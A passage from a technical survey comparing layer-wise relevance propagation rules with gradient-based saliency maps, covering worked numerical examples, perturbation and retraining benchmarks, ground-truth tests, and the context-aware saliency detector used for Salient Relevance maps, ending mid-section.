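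Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a network trained to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Plain gradients put much of their weight on the empty border of the image, while the zB rule covered the whole target digit. For photographs, the team used zB for the first layer and LRP-z+ for the rest. The maps highlighted the dorsal fin of a shark and the head of a cat, but for a scooter in a busy street they assigned much of the relevance to the background.

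Montavon and colleagues also compared the deep Taylor maps with maps from the 2015 rules. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one photo network, but its maps were too sparse on another and contained a lot of negative relevance on the digits. The deep Taylor maps looked similar in all three cases. However, they conceded that the 2015 rules gave sharper maps and placed less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. All of these comparisons were visual. The numerical checks tested only whether the maps were positive and added up to the score, and they pointed out that a map giving every pixel the same value would pass both.

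### What the derivation assumes

The search for a root point can fail if a neuron has a positive bias, because the neuron may stay active even when its inputs reach the end of their range. Montavon and colleagues therefore trained their digit networks without positive biases. Pretrained networks already have them, so for those networks the researchers treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance.

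The derivation also leaves room for more than one root point. For h2, steepest descent finds a root 0.49 from the input, slightly nearer than the LRP-z+ root at 0.5, and both roots have only non-negative values. Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to one line segment because finding the nearest root within the allowed range can be difficult, which is a good computational reason but doesn't make the other root wrong.

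A more serious assumption concerns deep networks, where a neuron's relevance no longer equals its output. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the output times a factor that depends on the layers above. They treat this factor as constant during the expansion, arguing that it depends only weakly on the neuron's inputs.

In the small network, the whole difference between LRP-z+ and gradient × input comes from holding the factor constant. LRP-z+ passes the entire score to h1, the only neuron that raises it, so the relevance of h1 is f = 2·h1 − h2. The approximation replaces this with 5/3 times h1, and expanding that gives x1 a relevance of 1.67 and x2 a relevance of 3.33. Expanding f itself along the same line toward the origin gives 0 and 5, the same values as gradient × input.

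As an alternative, Montavon and colleagues trained a small extra model to predict each neuron's relevance from the layer below. On the digits, it produced maps of similar quality. This is mildly reassuring, but similar-looking maps can share the same error.

LRP-z+ also discards information that can matter. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, compare two tiny networks, each with inputs of (1, 1) and two hidden neurons whose outputs add up to the score:

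- Network A: ReLU(2·x1 − x2) + ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2) = 2
- Network B: ReLU(2·x1 − x2) + ReLU(−5·x1 + 6·x2) = 2

LRP-z+ divides the score equally between the inputs in both networks. Vukadin and colleagues argue that x2 should receive more in network B, because its positive contribution of 6 is three times the largest positive contribution of x1. The equal split is arguably worse than they suggest, because LRP-z+ assigns half the score to x1 even though setting x1 to zero in network B raises the score from 2 to 6. LRP-0 assigns −3 to x1 and 5 to x2.

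### LRP-γ and mixed rules

LRP-γ, a rule from 2019, is a compromise between LRP-0 and LRP-z+. It keeps the negative contributions but gives extra weight to the positive ones:

R_i←j = (z_ij + γ·z_ij⁺) / Σ (z + γ·z⁺) · R_j

The rule is the same as LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches LRP-z+ as γ grows. With γ = 1 in the small network, the contributions of 6 and −1 to the output become 12 and −1, so the score of 5 splits into 5.45 for h1 and −0.45 for h2. One layer down, h1 passes 1.82 to x1 and 3.64 to x2, and h2 passes −0.61 to x1 and 0.15 to x2. The totals are 1.21 for x1 and 3.79 for x2. With γ = 10, they are 1.61 and 3.39, already close to the LRP-z+ values.

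Different layers can use different rules. The deep Taylor maps of photographs already used zB at the pixels and LRP-z+ in the layers above. A common recipe for image networks today uses LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and zB at the pixels. Negative weights near the output help to separate one class from another, so they should be kept. In the convolutional layers, LRP-0 reproduces the noise of the gradient, and LRP-γ suppresses it by favouring positive contributions. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't determine where to switch rules or how large γ should be.

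The table compares the results for the small network. The bottom row shows how much the score falls when one input is set to zero.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2.5 | – |
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| LRP-0 at the output, LRP-z+ below | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| LRP-z+ | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Fall in score | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The gradient correctly describes small changes. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.5 leaves the score at 5, because h1 and h2 both shrink and the effects cancel. At 0.5, h2 switches off, so below that point nothing offsets the loss from h1 and the score falls to 4. Gradient × input misses this fall but gives the exact effect of removing x2. LRP-γ and LRP-z+ both show that x1 supports the score, but LRP-z+ overstates its effect, and both understate the effect of x2. The mixed rule matches the effect of x1 and comes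 closer than these two rules on x2. Two inputs are not enough to choose a rule, since other weights would change the order.

No method that conserves relevance could match the bottom row, because its entries add up to 6 while the score is 5. The effect of removing one input depends on whether the other is still there. Removing x1 lowers the score by 1 if x2 is present and by nothing if x2 is already gone. Removing x2 lowers it by 5 if x1 is present and by 4 if x1 is already gone. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders of removal gives 0.5 for x1 and 4.5 for x2, which add up to 5. This average is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that underlies another family of attribution methods.

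The effects also depend on how removal is defined. Sarpong and Commey identify the definition of an absent feature as one of the main choices that distinguish attribution methods. If removing x1 meant setting it to 0.5, perhaps because that is its average in the training data, the score would not change.

### Bounds on relevance and averages of maps

A different way to compare rules is to ask how large their values can become. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) proves limits for LRP-αβ and LRP-γ. For LRP-αβ, start with a total relevance of 1 at the output. After t layers, the positive relevances add up to at most

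2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and a similar limit applies to the negative ones. The formula does not contain the weights of the network. The corresponding limit for a gradient is a product of the sizes of the weight matrices, so larger weights allow larger gradients. In LRP-αβ, doubling all the weights into a neuron without a bias doubles both the top and the bottom of each fraction and leaves the shares unchanged.

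These worst-case limits are loose. With β = 0, relevance stays positive and its total never exceeds 1, yet the formula gives a limit of 4 after three layers. With β = 1, the formula gives 32, while Gibaru and Nyiri derive a limit of 3^t for positive and negative relevance together, which is 27 after three layers. In practice, totals are far below even this limit. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern image network with dozens of layers, they measured a median total of 21 times the score.

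For LRP-γ, the limit holds only if γ is large enough that the negative contributions at each neuron are less than √γ times the positive ones. If γ = 100 meets this condition, one layer can turn a relevance of 1 into at most 1.11 of positive and 0.11 of negative relevance.

The limits matter most to people who average maps over many noisy or otherwise altered copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. The wider the range of values a pixel can take in the map, the more copies the average needs to converge. The constant that controls this depends on the size of the weights for gradients and LRP-ε, but not for LRP-αβ. The averaged map could still be misleading, even if it converges quickly.

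The same work tests faithfulness directly by altering pixels in order of relevance in 1,000 ImageNet photos for three networks. Faithfulness fell when β was too high or γ too low. For SwinV2-Tiny, one of the three networks, γ = 10 was too low and γ = 1,000 was suitable. A value of γ that works on one network may therefore fail badly on another.

### One principle for several rules

Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a new justification in November 2026. They treat relevance as a flow that runs backward through the network like current through a circuit, so that what enters a hidden neuron must also leave it. Many flows satisfy this condition, so they take a reference from the forward pass, such as the positive contributions z⁺, and look for the flow whose proportions at every neuron differ least from it, as measured by relative entropy.

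For a non-negative reference ρ, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_j R_j · Σ_i q_ij · log(q_ij / k_ij)

where q_ij is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i, and k_ij is that input's share of the reference, ρ_ij / Σ ρ. In the small network under LRP-z+, h1 has a relevance of 5 and reference shares of 1/3 and 2/3. Sending 2.5 to each input would conserve relevance, but at a relative entropy of about 0.29. Sending 1.67 and 3.33 reduces it to zero.

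Gibaru and Nyiri prove that there is exactly one best flow, provided the reference does not sum to zero at any neuron that matters. Using z⁺ as the reference gives LRP-z+, and using a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives LRP-αβ. Using the signed contributions gives LRP-0, but the entropy then needs an extra condition on signs, because ordinary entropy is defined only for non-negative shares.

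This elegantly puts the rules in one framework, but it doesn't settle which rule to use. The minimum is always zero, so the best flow copies the proportions of the reference, and anyone who prefers LRP-z+ to LRP-0 must now explain why z⁺ is the better reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees faithfulness.

The framework does suggest new rules, including one in which the balance between positive and negative contributions varies from neuron to neuron. A neuron whose output is 80% of the largest in its layer sends 80% of its relevance to the inputs that raised its sum and 20% to those that lowered it. Gibaru and Nyiri call these weights Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's principle that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

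Another new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, compares the amounts flowing along each connection instead of the proportions at each neuron. Multiplying a hidden neuron's output by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves the network's scores the same but can change the Sinkhorn map, though not the LRP-z+ map.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16, a ReLU network. To measure faithfulness on 200 photos, they blurred square patches in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. Localisation is the share of relevance, ignoring sign, that falls on the animal in 200 photos of cats and dogs. Class similarity is the rank correlation between the maps for the network's top two classes in 50 photos, where 1 means both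 maps rank the pixels identically.

| Rule | Share of score left to biases | Faithfulness | Localisation | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| LRP-z+ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Hebbian weights | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

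LRP-αβ here includes the correction for neurons without negative contributions. With LRP-0, only 8% of the score reaches the pixels, and the map does little better than a random one in the faithfulness test. The test puts LRP-0 at some disadvantage, because its values alternate in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancel when summed over a patch. Still, the wide gap supports the view that other rules can improve on gradient × input.

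The improvement has a drawback, because every rule except LRP-0 ranks the pixels almost identically for both classes. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that in these rules the choice of class enters only through the output layer, and the rest of the backward pass spreads the relevance in nearly the same way for each class. A map with a high faithfulness score may therefore show where the network found evidence without showing why it preferred one class to another. The localisation figures also need careful interpretation, because they increase when relevance falls on the animal, whether or not the network used the background.

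They also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The score barely changed, but the noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 maps changed by a median of 1.5%, compared with 0.06% for LRP-z+, 0.07% for LRP-αβ and 0.11% for the Hebbian weights.

The small network shows how LRP-0 relevances can jump when an input barely changes. With x2 fixed at 2, h2 switches on as x1 rises past 0.5. The score is 5 on both sides of this point, but LRP-0 gives x1 and x2 relevances of 1 and 4 just below it and 0 and 5 just above it. The relevances jump because h2's tiny output is the sum of two contributions of about 1 and −1, and LRP-0 passes both on at full size. LRP-z+ gives 1 and 4 on both sides.

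LRP-αβ can still change abruptly. In this network, the output's only negative contribution comes from h2, and the relevances under the corrected rule jump from 1 and 4 to −8 and 13 when h2 switches on. Neurons in large networks nearly always have other negative contributions, which fits the small change that Gibaru and Nyiri measured on VGG-16.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, by contrast, LRP-z+ lost a median of 45% of the score at skip connections. The network's activation function, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that can produce negative outputs, and the skip connections add such values together. Where both terms of a sum are negative, LRP-z+ has no positive contribution through which to pass relevance back. Letting the rule use the negative contributions at those points restored conservation.

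On this network, LRP-0 also differed from gradient × input, with a rank correlation of only 0.12 between their maps. LRP-0 was clearly more faithful, scoring 0.216 against 0.063. The corrected LRP-z+ also scored 0.216, so it no longer had the large lead over LRP-0 that it had on VGG-16. The Hebbian weights scored higher, at 0.249, although they had been slightly behind LRP-z+ on VGG-16.

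## 2015 to 2026: testing relevance maps against gradient saliency

Pixel flipping, the test in the first LRP paper, suits handwritten digits because black has an obvious opposite, which most colours in a photograph lack. Also in 2015, Samek, Binder and colleagues, five of the six people who had introduced LRP, adapted the test for photographs. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* used it to compare LRP with gradient saliency and deconvolution. Deconvolution is an older method that sends a signal backward through the network's filters and discards negative values at each ReLU layer.

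### The perturbation test on photographs

The test follows a map's ranking and measures how fast the class score falls:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them from most to least relevant according to the map.
2. Record the network's score for the class it predicts.
3. Fill the top-ranked square with random pixel values and record the score again.
4. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones altered, and continue for 100 squares.
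5. Average the drop in score over all the steps and all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, where k runs from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 7, 5 and 4 as three squares are replaced. The drops from the original score are 0, 3, 5 and 6, so the AOPC is 14/4 = 3.5. If the score falls to 9, 8 and 4 under another ranking, the AOPC is 9/4 = 2.25. A map's AOPC is higher when the squares that most affect the score come early in its ranking.

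Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photos from each of three collections. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, and ILSVRC2012 contains the objects of the ImageNet contest. An existing network trained on MIT Places classified the scenes, and the Caffe network from the first LRP experiments classified the objects. Each square covers 0.157% of the image, and the test alters 15.7% of each photo in total. Because the replacement values are random, the researchers repeated the process ten times.

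LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then gradient saliency. LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ, but Samek and colleagues had kept the original LRP paper's settings and expected the two to perform similarly after tuning. With the same network, the gradient ranking was worse than random on SUN397 but at first clearly better than random on MIT Places. They attributed this difference to the network having been trained on MIT Places but not on SUN397, which made its derivatives less reliable on SUN397.

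They also said the test may put gradients at a disadvantage, because a gradient describes the effect of moving pixels in one particular direction, while the test is meant to find regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction. A pixel can have a large derivative without belonging to such a region. They thought the set-up slightly disadvantaged LRP too, because LRP treats a score of zero as neutral, and a network trained to choose among many classes may be most uncertain at some positive score.

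More seriously, the test did not include gradient × input. With a small ε, LRP-ε nearly equals gradient × input on a ReLU network, so part of LRP's lead over the plain gradient could come from multiplying the gradient by the pixel values.

The AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the AOPC of its maps correlated with its accuracy during training. A higher AOPC on a different network therefore doesn't mean a better explanation method, though the measure can still rank maps of the same network.

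### File size and entropy

Samek and colleagues also argued that a good map should be simple, because it should highlight only the relevant regions. They measured simplicity by the size of each map's compressed image file, since random speckle compresses badly. The table gives the average sizes for ILSVRC2012, and the order was the same for the other two collections.

| Method | PNG file | JPEG file |
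|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 177 KB | 22 KB |
| Deconvolution | 164 KB | 18 KB |
| LRP | 154 KB | 13 KB |

LRP maps also had the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. These figures confirm that LRP maps look cleaner, but they are not evidence of faithfulness, because a blank map would have the smallest file. Samek and colleagues treated complexity only as an auxiliary criterion, which seems right.

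### Deleting words

Researchers can run a similar test on text, using words instead of squares. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) trained networks to sort posts from 20 internet discussion groups by topic. The best network classified about 80% of the test posts correctly. They took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each, in the order given by LRP or by the squared gradient. The networks represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero.

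For posts that the network had classified correctly, deleting the words with the most LRP relevance reduced accuracy fastest. The methods differed more on posts that the network had misclassified. Deleting the words that LRP marked as evidence against the correct topic raised accuracy the most, whereas deleting the words with the lowest gradient scores had even less effect than deleting words at random. Because gradient scores are squared derivatives, they are never negative. The lowest ones mark words that hardly affect the network's score for a class, so the method cannot identify words that count against that class.

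The two methods mostly agreed on the most important word. Across 1,165 posts from three groups, they gave the same top word in 81.9% of posts, the same top two words in 42.6% and the same top four in 4.0%.

However, the test deletes a word by setting its embedding to zero, which favors LRP. The network consisted of ReLU and max-pooling units, and Arras and colleagues used LRP with a small ε, so the word relevances are close to gradient × input. For a given word, gradient × input is exactly how much the score falls when the embedding is set to zero, as long as no unit switches on or off and no maximum moves to another word. LRP therefore comes close to predicting the effect of deleting a word in this test.

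In a second experiment, which didn't involve deleting words, Arras and colleagues weighted each word's embedding by its relevance, added up the results to summarize each post, and checked whether posts with similar summaries had the same topic. The best version gave the right topic for 80.8% of the posts with LRP and 79.9% with gradients, compared with 68.2% for a standard weighting by word frequency. LRP's lead over gradients was less than one percentage point, so gradients also gave high weight to most of the useful words.

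*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended LRP to recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. It reported better results for LRP than for a gradient-based method in explaining predictions of whether a sentence is positive or negative.

### Retraining after removal

The main objection to perturbation tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the network's training data. If the score falls when random squares cover part of a dog, the squares may have hidden important information, or their unfamiliar appearance may have lowered the score.

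Removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy because the altered photos look unfamiliar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photos fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and most of the original fall came from the photos' unfamiliar appearance.

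ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, uses a map to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains five new networks on the altered images. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new networks should do badly.

The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

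The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks after the removal of 90% of the pixels. Lower figures are better for the map.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient, with sign | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
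| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

VarGrad makes noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but takes the variance of their gradients instead of the average. The plain gradient did worse than both random choice and a simple edge detector that ignores the network. This comparison was harsh on gradient saliency maps, which ignore the gradient's sign, because the ranking kept the sign and so put pixels with large negative derivatives last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients first, which ranks pixels the same way as dropping the sign, the results were slightly better than random.

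ROAR did not test LRP. Hooker and colleagues chose methods with public code and clear instructions that were easy to apply to their network, and warned against extending their results to methods they had not tested. The experiment therefore casts doubt on gradient saliency without showing that LRP would have done better.

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new networks differ from the one the map explains and may learn to use information that the original ignored. If the removed pixels are scattered, a new network can infer much of what is missing from their neighbours. It can't do this if an entire object is removed, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two most successful methods seemed to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in ROAR. The same bias would probably favour any map that marks regions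 instead of dots, whether or not the original network used the whole region.

### Tasks with known answers

Another way around the objection is to choose a task where the relevant part of the input is known in advance, so that neither the inputs nor the network has to be altered. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small recurrent networks to add two numbers hidden in a sequence of irrelevant ones. Gradient × input and one version of LRP gave the two numbers relevances that correlated perfectly with their values, and gave almost no relevance to the rest of the sequence. The plain gradient performed so poorly that they left it out of the results. It failed because the derivative of a sum with respect to either number is 1, whatever the number is. The gradient of a perfect adding network would therefore be correct but would not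 show how much each number contributed.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) did something similar for images. They used computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object in the scene matters for a question like this, and which one depends on the question. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly.

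They scored each map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-valued pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The table gives averages over the correctly answered questions. The last column includes only objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
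|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The average target covers about 2.6% of the image, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Gradients therefore located the object far better than chance, and for large objects they came fairly close to LRP. LRP's advantage was greatest for small objects.

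The scores are somewhat too high for all the methods, because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each one on the same questions. A user who explains an ordinary photo network has no known correct explanations for choosing settings this way. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with its inventors' recommended settings. LRP depended less on fine adjustments, as long as it used the right kind of rule. The best version used LRP-z+ in the hidden layers and the zB rule at the pixels, as in deep Taylor decomposition, but using LRP-z+ in every layer still scored 0.80.

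LRP-ε in every layer, by contrast, performed "very poorly", which fits the low score of gradient × input in the table. Multiplying by the pixel values did not improve on the plain gradient here, so LRP's lead must come from the propagation rule. This also answers the doubt about the 2015 photo test, at least for this network. Arras and colleagues suspected that gradient × input would have done better if they had shifted the pixel values to bring the grey background close to zero. But that gain would come from the method's implicit baseline of zero, not from a better account of the network.

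The test assumes that the network bases its answer on the target object. This is plausible but not certain, since the network could infer an object's shape from its shadow. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object itself. The mass accuracies barely changed, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.49 for the gradient.

When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network wrongly answered "brown". Every method Arras and colleagues tried, including the gradient, put no relevance on the ball. They concluded that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder nearby. Someone who expected the maps to highlight the ball would have called them all wrong, even though they probably showed correctly which object the network had used.

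CLEVR-XAI and ROAR give conflicting results for some methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual image. It did worse than random in ROAR but reached a mass accuracy of 0.71 on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that ROAR's retrained networks differ too much from the original one. The choice of reference image may also contribute. Hooker and colleagues used a black image for ROAR, and with a black image the mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI fell to 0.27.

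### A forecast with known equations

In all the tests so far, the correct answer was the part of the input that the prediction came from. This favors LRP over the gradient, which measures something else. Higgs and colleagues' 2026 study of the Lorenz system is fairer in this respect because it has a separate correct answer for each kind of map.

The path of this chaotic system, plotted in its three variables x, y and z, resembles the two wings of a butterfly. Higgs and colleagues knew the equations their network had learned to imitate, so they could calculate how much a small change in each variable would actually change the future state. They used this as their reference for the gradient, and multiplied it by the current state to get a second reference for gradient × input and LRP.

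Each kind of map matched its own reference closely and the references for other kinds poorly. The correlation between magnitudes was 0.86 to 0.99 for matching pairs, excluding LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched pairs. The gradient was thus a good guide to where a small measurement error would spoil the forecast, and LRP to how much each variable contributed to it.

The difference is clearest at the centre of the butterfly, where x and y are close to zero. A small push there can send the path into either wing, so the gradient is large for y and next largest for x. Gradient × input gives both variables little relevance there because it multiplies their gradients by values near zero. A forecaster deciding what to measure more precisely needs the gradient map, and the gradient × input map would badly mislead them.

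LRP-ε and LRP-γ added little to gradient × input, with which they had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.68 for LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, although Higgs and colleagues used that rule in only one layer and LRP-ε in the others. This version of LRP also agreed least with its reference, yet essentially the same rule had been the most accurate on CLEVR-XAI. Ignoring negative contributions helps to locate the object behind an answer, but in a forecast, influences that lower the predicted value matter as much as those that raise it.

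Each method scores well against its matching reference partly because the reference applies the same formula to the true equations instead of the network. The scores therefore don't show which formula better defines importance. A poor match can also come from the network rather than the method. The maps agreed least with the equations in the stable wings of the butterfly, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can forecast well without having learned the correct influence of each variable. A gradient map that contradicts the physics there may still describe the network accurately.

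### Choosing between LRP and the gradient

LRP is better than gradient saliency for finding which parts of a photo a network's score came from, provided that the propagation rule suits the network. CLEVR-XAI is the strongest evidence because it altered neither the images nor the network. LRP's developers took part in that study and in the photo and word tests, so independent results are especially valuable. The 2026 tests on VGG-16 by Gibaru and Nyiri also support this conclusion, since LRP-z+ was far more faithful than LRP-0, which is equivalent to gradient × input.

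The recommendation does not apply to every rule or every kind of data. On images, applying LRP-ε throughout the network probably loses most of the benefit. For text and for forecasts with a few variables, gradient × input may be enough, and discarding negative contributions can do harm.

The gradient measures, by definition, the effect of a small change to the input, and no version of LRP replaces it for that purpose. In 2024, Vukadin and colleagues proposed combining faithfulness, robustness and localisation into a single score for ranking explanation methods. Such a score is convenient, but a user cannot decide from it whether to measure contribution or sensitivity. In the Lorenz system, that decision mattered more than the choice between LRP-ε and gradient × input.

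## 2017 to 2019: how a Salient Relevance map is made

Even a faithful LRP map can be hard to read, because neighbouring pixels often have very different values. *Beyond saliency* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2017) criticises this scatter and adds a second step, a region detector that turns the LRP heatmap into a Salient Relevance (SR) map. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2017 and in the journal *Image and Vision Computing* in 2019.

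### The complaint about isolated pixels

Li and colleagues wrote that an LRP map "fails to reveal key structural information", so that a viewer cannot see which areas matter to the network. Their main example is a photo of a grand piano that AlexNet, a 2012 image network, classified correctly. The LRP map had bright pixels on the piano, but also so many elsewhere, especially near the top of the picture, that the piano was hard to make out.

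They assumed that the relevant pixels should lie on the piano, since the network had recognised it. This standard rests on plausibility, and earlier LRP results give reason to doubt it. In the digit experiments, for instance, the blank area beside a 3 was evidence against an 8. The heatmap alone doesn't show whether the bright pixels away from the piano are noise or mark something in the room that raised the score for "grand piano".

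Li and colleagues also argued that because people recognise things by regions more than by single pixels, a map made of regions would come closer to how people see. This is a good reason to show people regions, but weaker evidence that the network used them. They added that a network's score also depends mostly on certain areas of an image, which they called attention areas. The term is unrelated to the attention layers in newer networks. Their two main networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, have no such layers.

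### The context-aware detector

Goferman, Zelnik-Manor and Tal built the detector for photographs and described it in *Context-Aware Saliency Detection* (2010). Earlier programs either predicted where people look first or picked out one dominant object. They wanted to find everything that conveys what a photo is about. In a picture of an Olympic weightlifter, that includes the weights and the Olympic logo as well as the athlete. They used the detector to resize photos without distorting the important parts and to cut out pieces for collages.

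They took four principles from the psychology of attention:

- **Local contrast:** distinctive colours and patterns are salient, while uniform or blurred areas are not.
- **Rarity:** features that occur often in the image lose saliency.
- **Grouping:** salient pixels cluster around one or a few centres.
- **High-level factors:** some things, such as faces, attract attention whatever their contrast.

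The formulas below cover the first three. For the fourth, Goferman and colleagues ran a separate face detector and took the larger of the two values at each pixel. They left the face detector out when they compared their method with others.

The program compares small square patches instead of single pixels. For a patch p_i centred on pixel i and another patch p_j, the dissimilarity is

d(p_i, p_j) = d_color / (1 + c · d_position)

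Here d_color is the Euclidean distance between the colours of the two patches, scaled to between 0 and 1. A patch of 7 × 7 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 147 numbers. The colours are in CIE L\*a\*b\*, a system with one axis for lightness and two for hue, in which distances roughly match the differences people see. d_position is the distance between the patches in the image, divided by the image's longer side. The constant c is 3.

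Suppose two patches have a colour distance of 0.4. If they are in the same place, d = 0.4. If they are half an image apart, d = 0.4 / (1 + 3 · 0.5) = 0.16, so the same difference in colour counts for less. This reflects an assumption that in photographs, grass or sky has look-alikes all over the picture, whereas the parts of an object mostly resemble other parts close by. A patch should therefore be less salient if its look-alikes are far away.

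For each patch, the program finds the K = 64 patches with the smallest d and computes

S_i = 1 − exp(−(1/K) · Σ d(p_i, q_k))

where q_k is the k-th of these patches. If all 64 have d = 0.4, the saliency is 0.33. If they all have d = 0.16, it is 0.15, and if they are exact copies, it is zero. The program can ignore the remaining patches, because if even the 64 most similar ones differ strongly, the rest do too.

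The program repeats this at four image scales and averages the results into S̄_i. At each scale, it also searches for matches in copies of the image at half and a quarter of that scale. Uniform background has close matches at every scale and stays dark. A pixel that is distinctive only at some scales gets an intermediate value. For example, values of 0.3 at two scales and 0.1 at the other two average to 0.2.

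The last step favours the surroundings of the most salient pixels. A pixel counts as attended if its average saliency exceeds 0.8, and every other pixel gets the value

Ŝ_i = S̄_i · (1 − d_foci(i))

where d_foci is the distance to the nearest attended pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two pixels with a saliency of 0.5, one at a distance of 0.1 and the other at 0.7, drop to 0.45 and 0.15. Goferman and colleagues wrote that this step increases the saliency of interesting background near an object. But the factor never exceeds 1, so the step can only dim pixels. Nearby background gains only in comparison with distant background.

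| Setting | Value in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Weight of position, c | 3 |
| Similar patches, K | 64 |
| Patch size | 7 × 7 pixels, with 50% overlap |
| Longest side of the image | 250 pixels |
| Scales averaged | 100%, 80%, 50% and 30% |
| Smallest copy searched for matches | 20% |
| Threshold for attended pixels | 0.8 |

### A threshold the formula cannot reach

With these settings, no pixel could pass the threshold of 0.8. Since d_color is at most 1, d is also at most 1, and a pixel's saliency is at most 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63. An average of four such values has the same limit, so the last step would have no attended pixels from which to measure distances.

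The actual maximum saliency is even lower, because the search picks the patches with the smallest d, and among patches with equal colour distances these are the farthest away. For example, if a patch at the centre of a square image differs as much as possible in colour from every other patch, its 64 "most similar" patches lie in the four corners, at a positional distance of about 2/3. Each has d = 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, so the central patch's saliency is only 0.28.

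The maps must therefore be rescaled before the threshold is applied, although Goferman and colleagues described no such step in 2010. The obvious choice is to divide each map by its largest value. If that value is 0.28, every pixel originally above 0.22 counts as attended.

After such a division, the brightest pixel in an SR map always has the value 1, so every image with any variation has at least one attended area. Even if a network's relevance were spread thinly over the whole photo, the map would still have a bright focus. The brightness would show which part of the heatmap stood out most, but not by how much.

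### From the photo to the SR map

Li and colleagues make an SR map in four steps:

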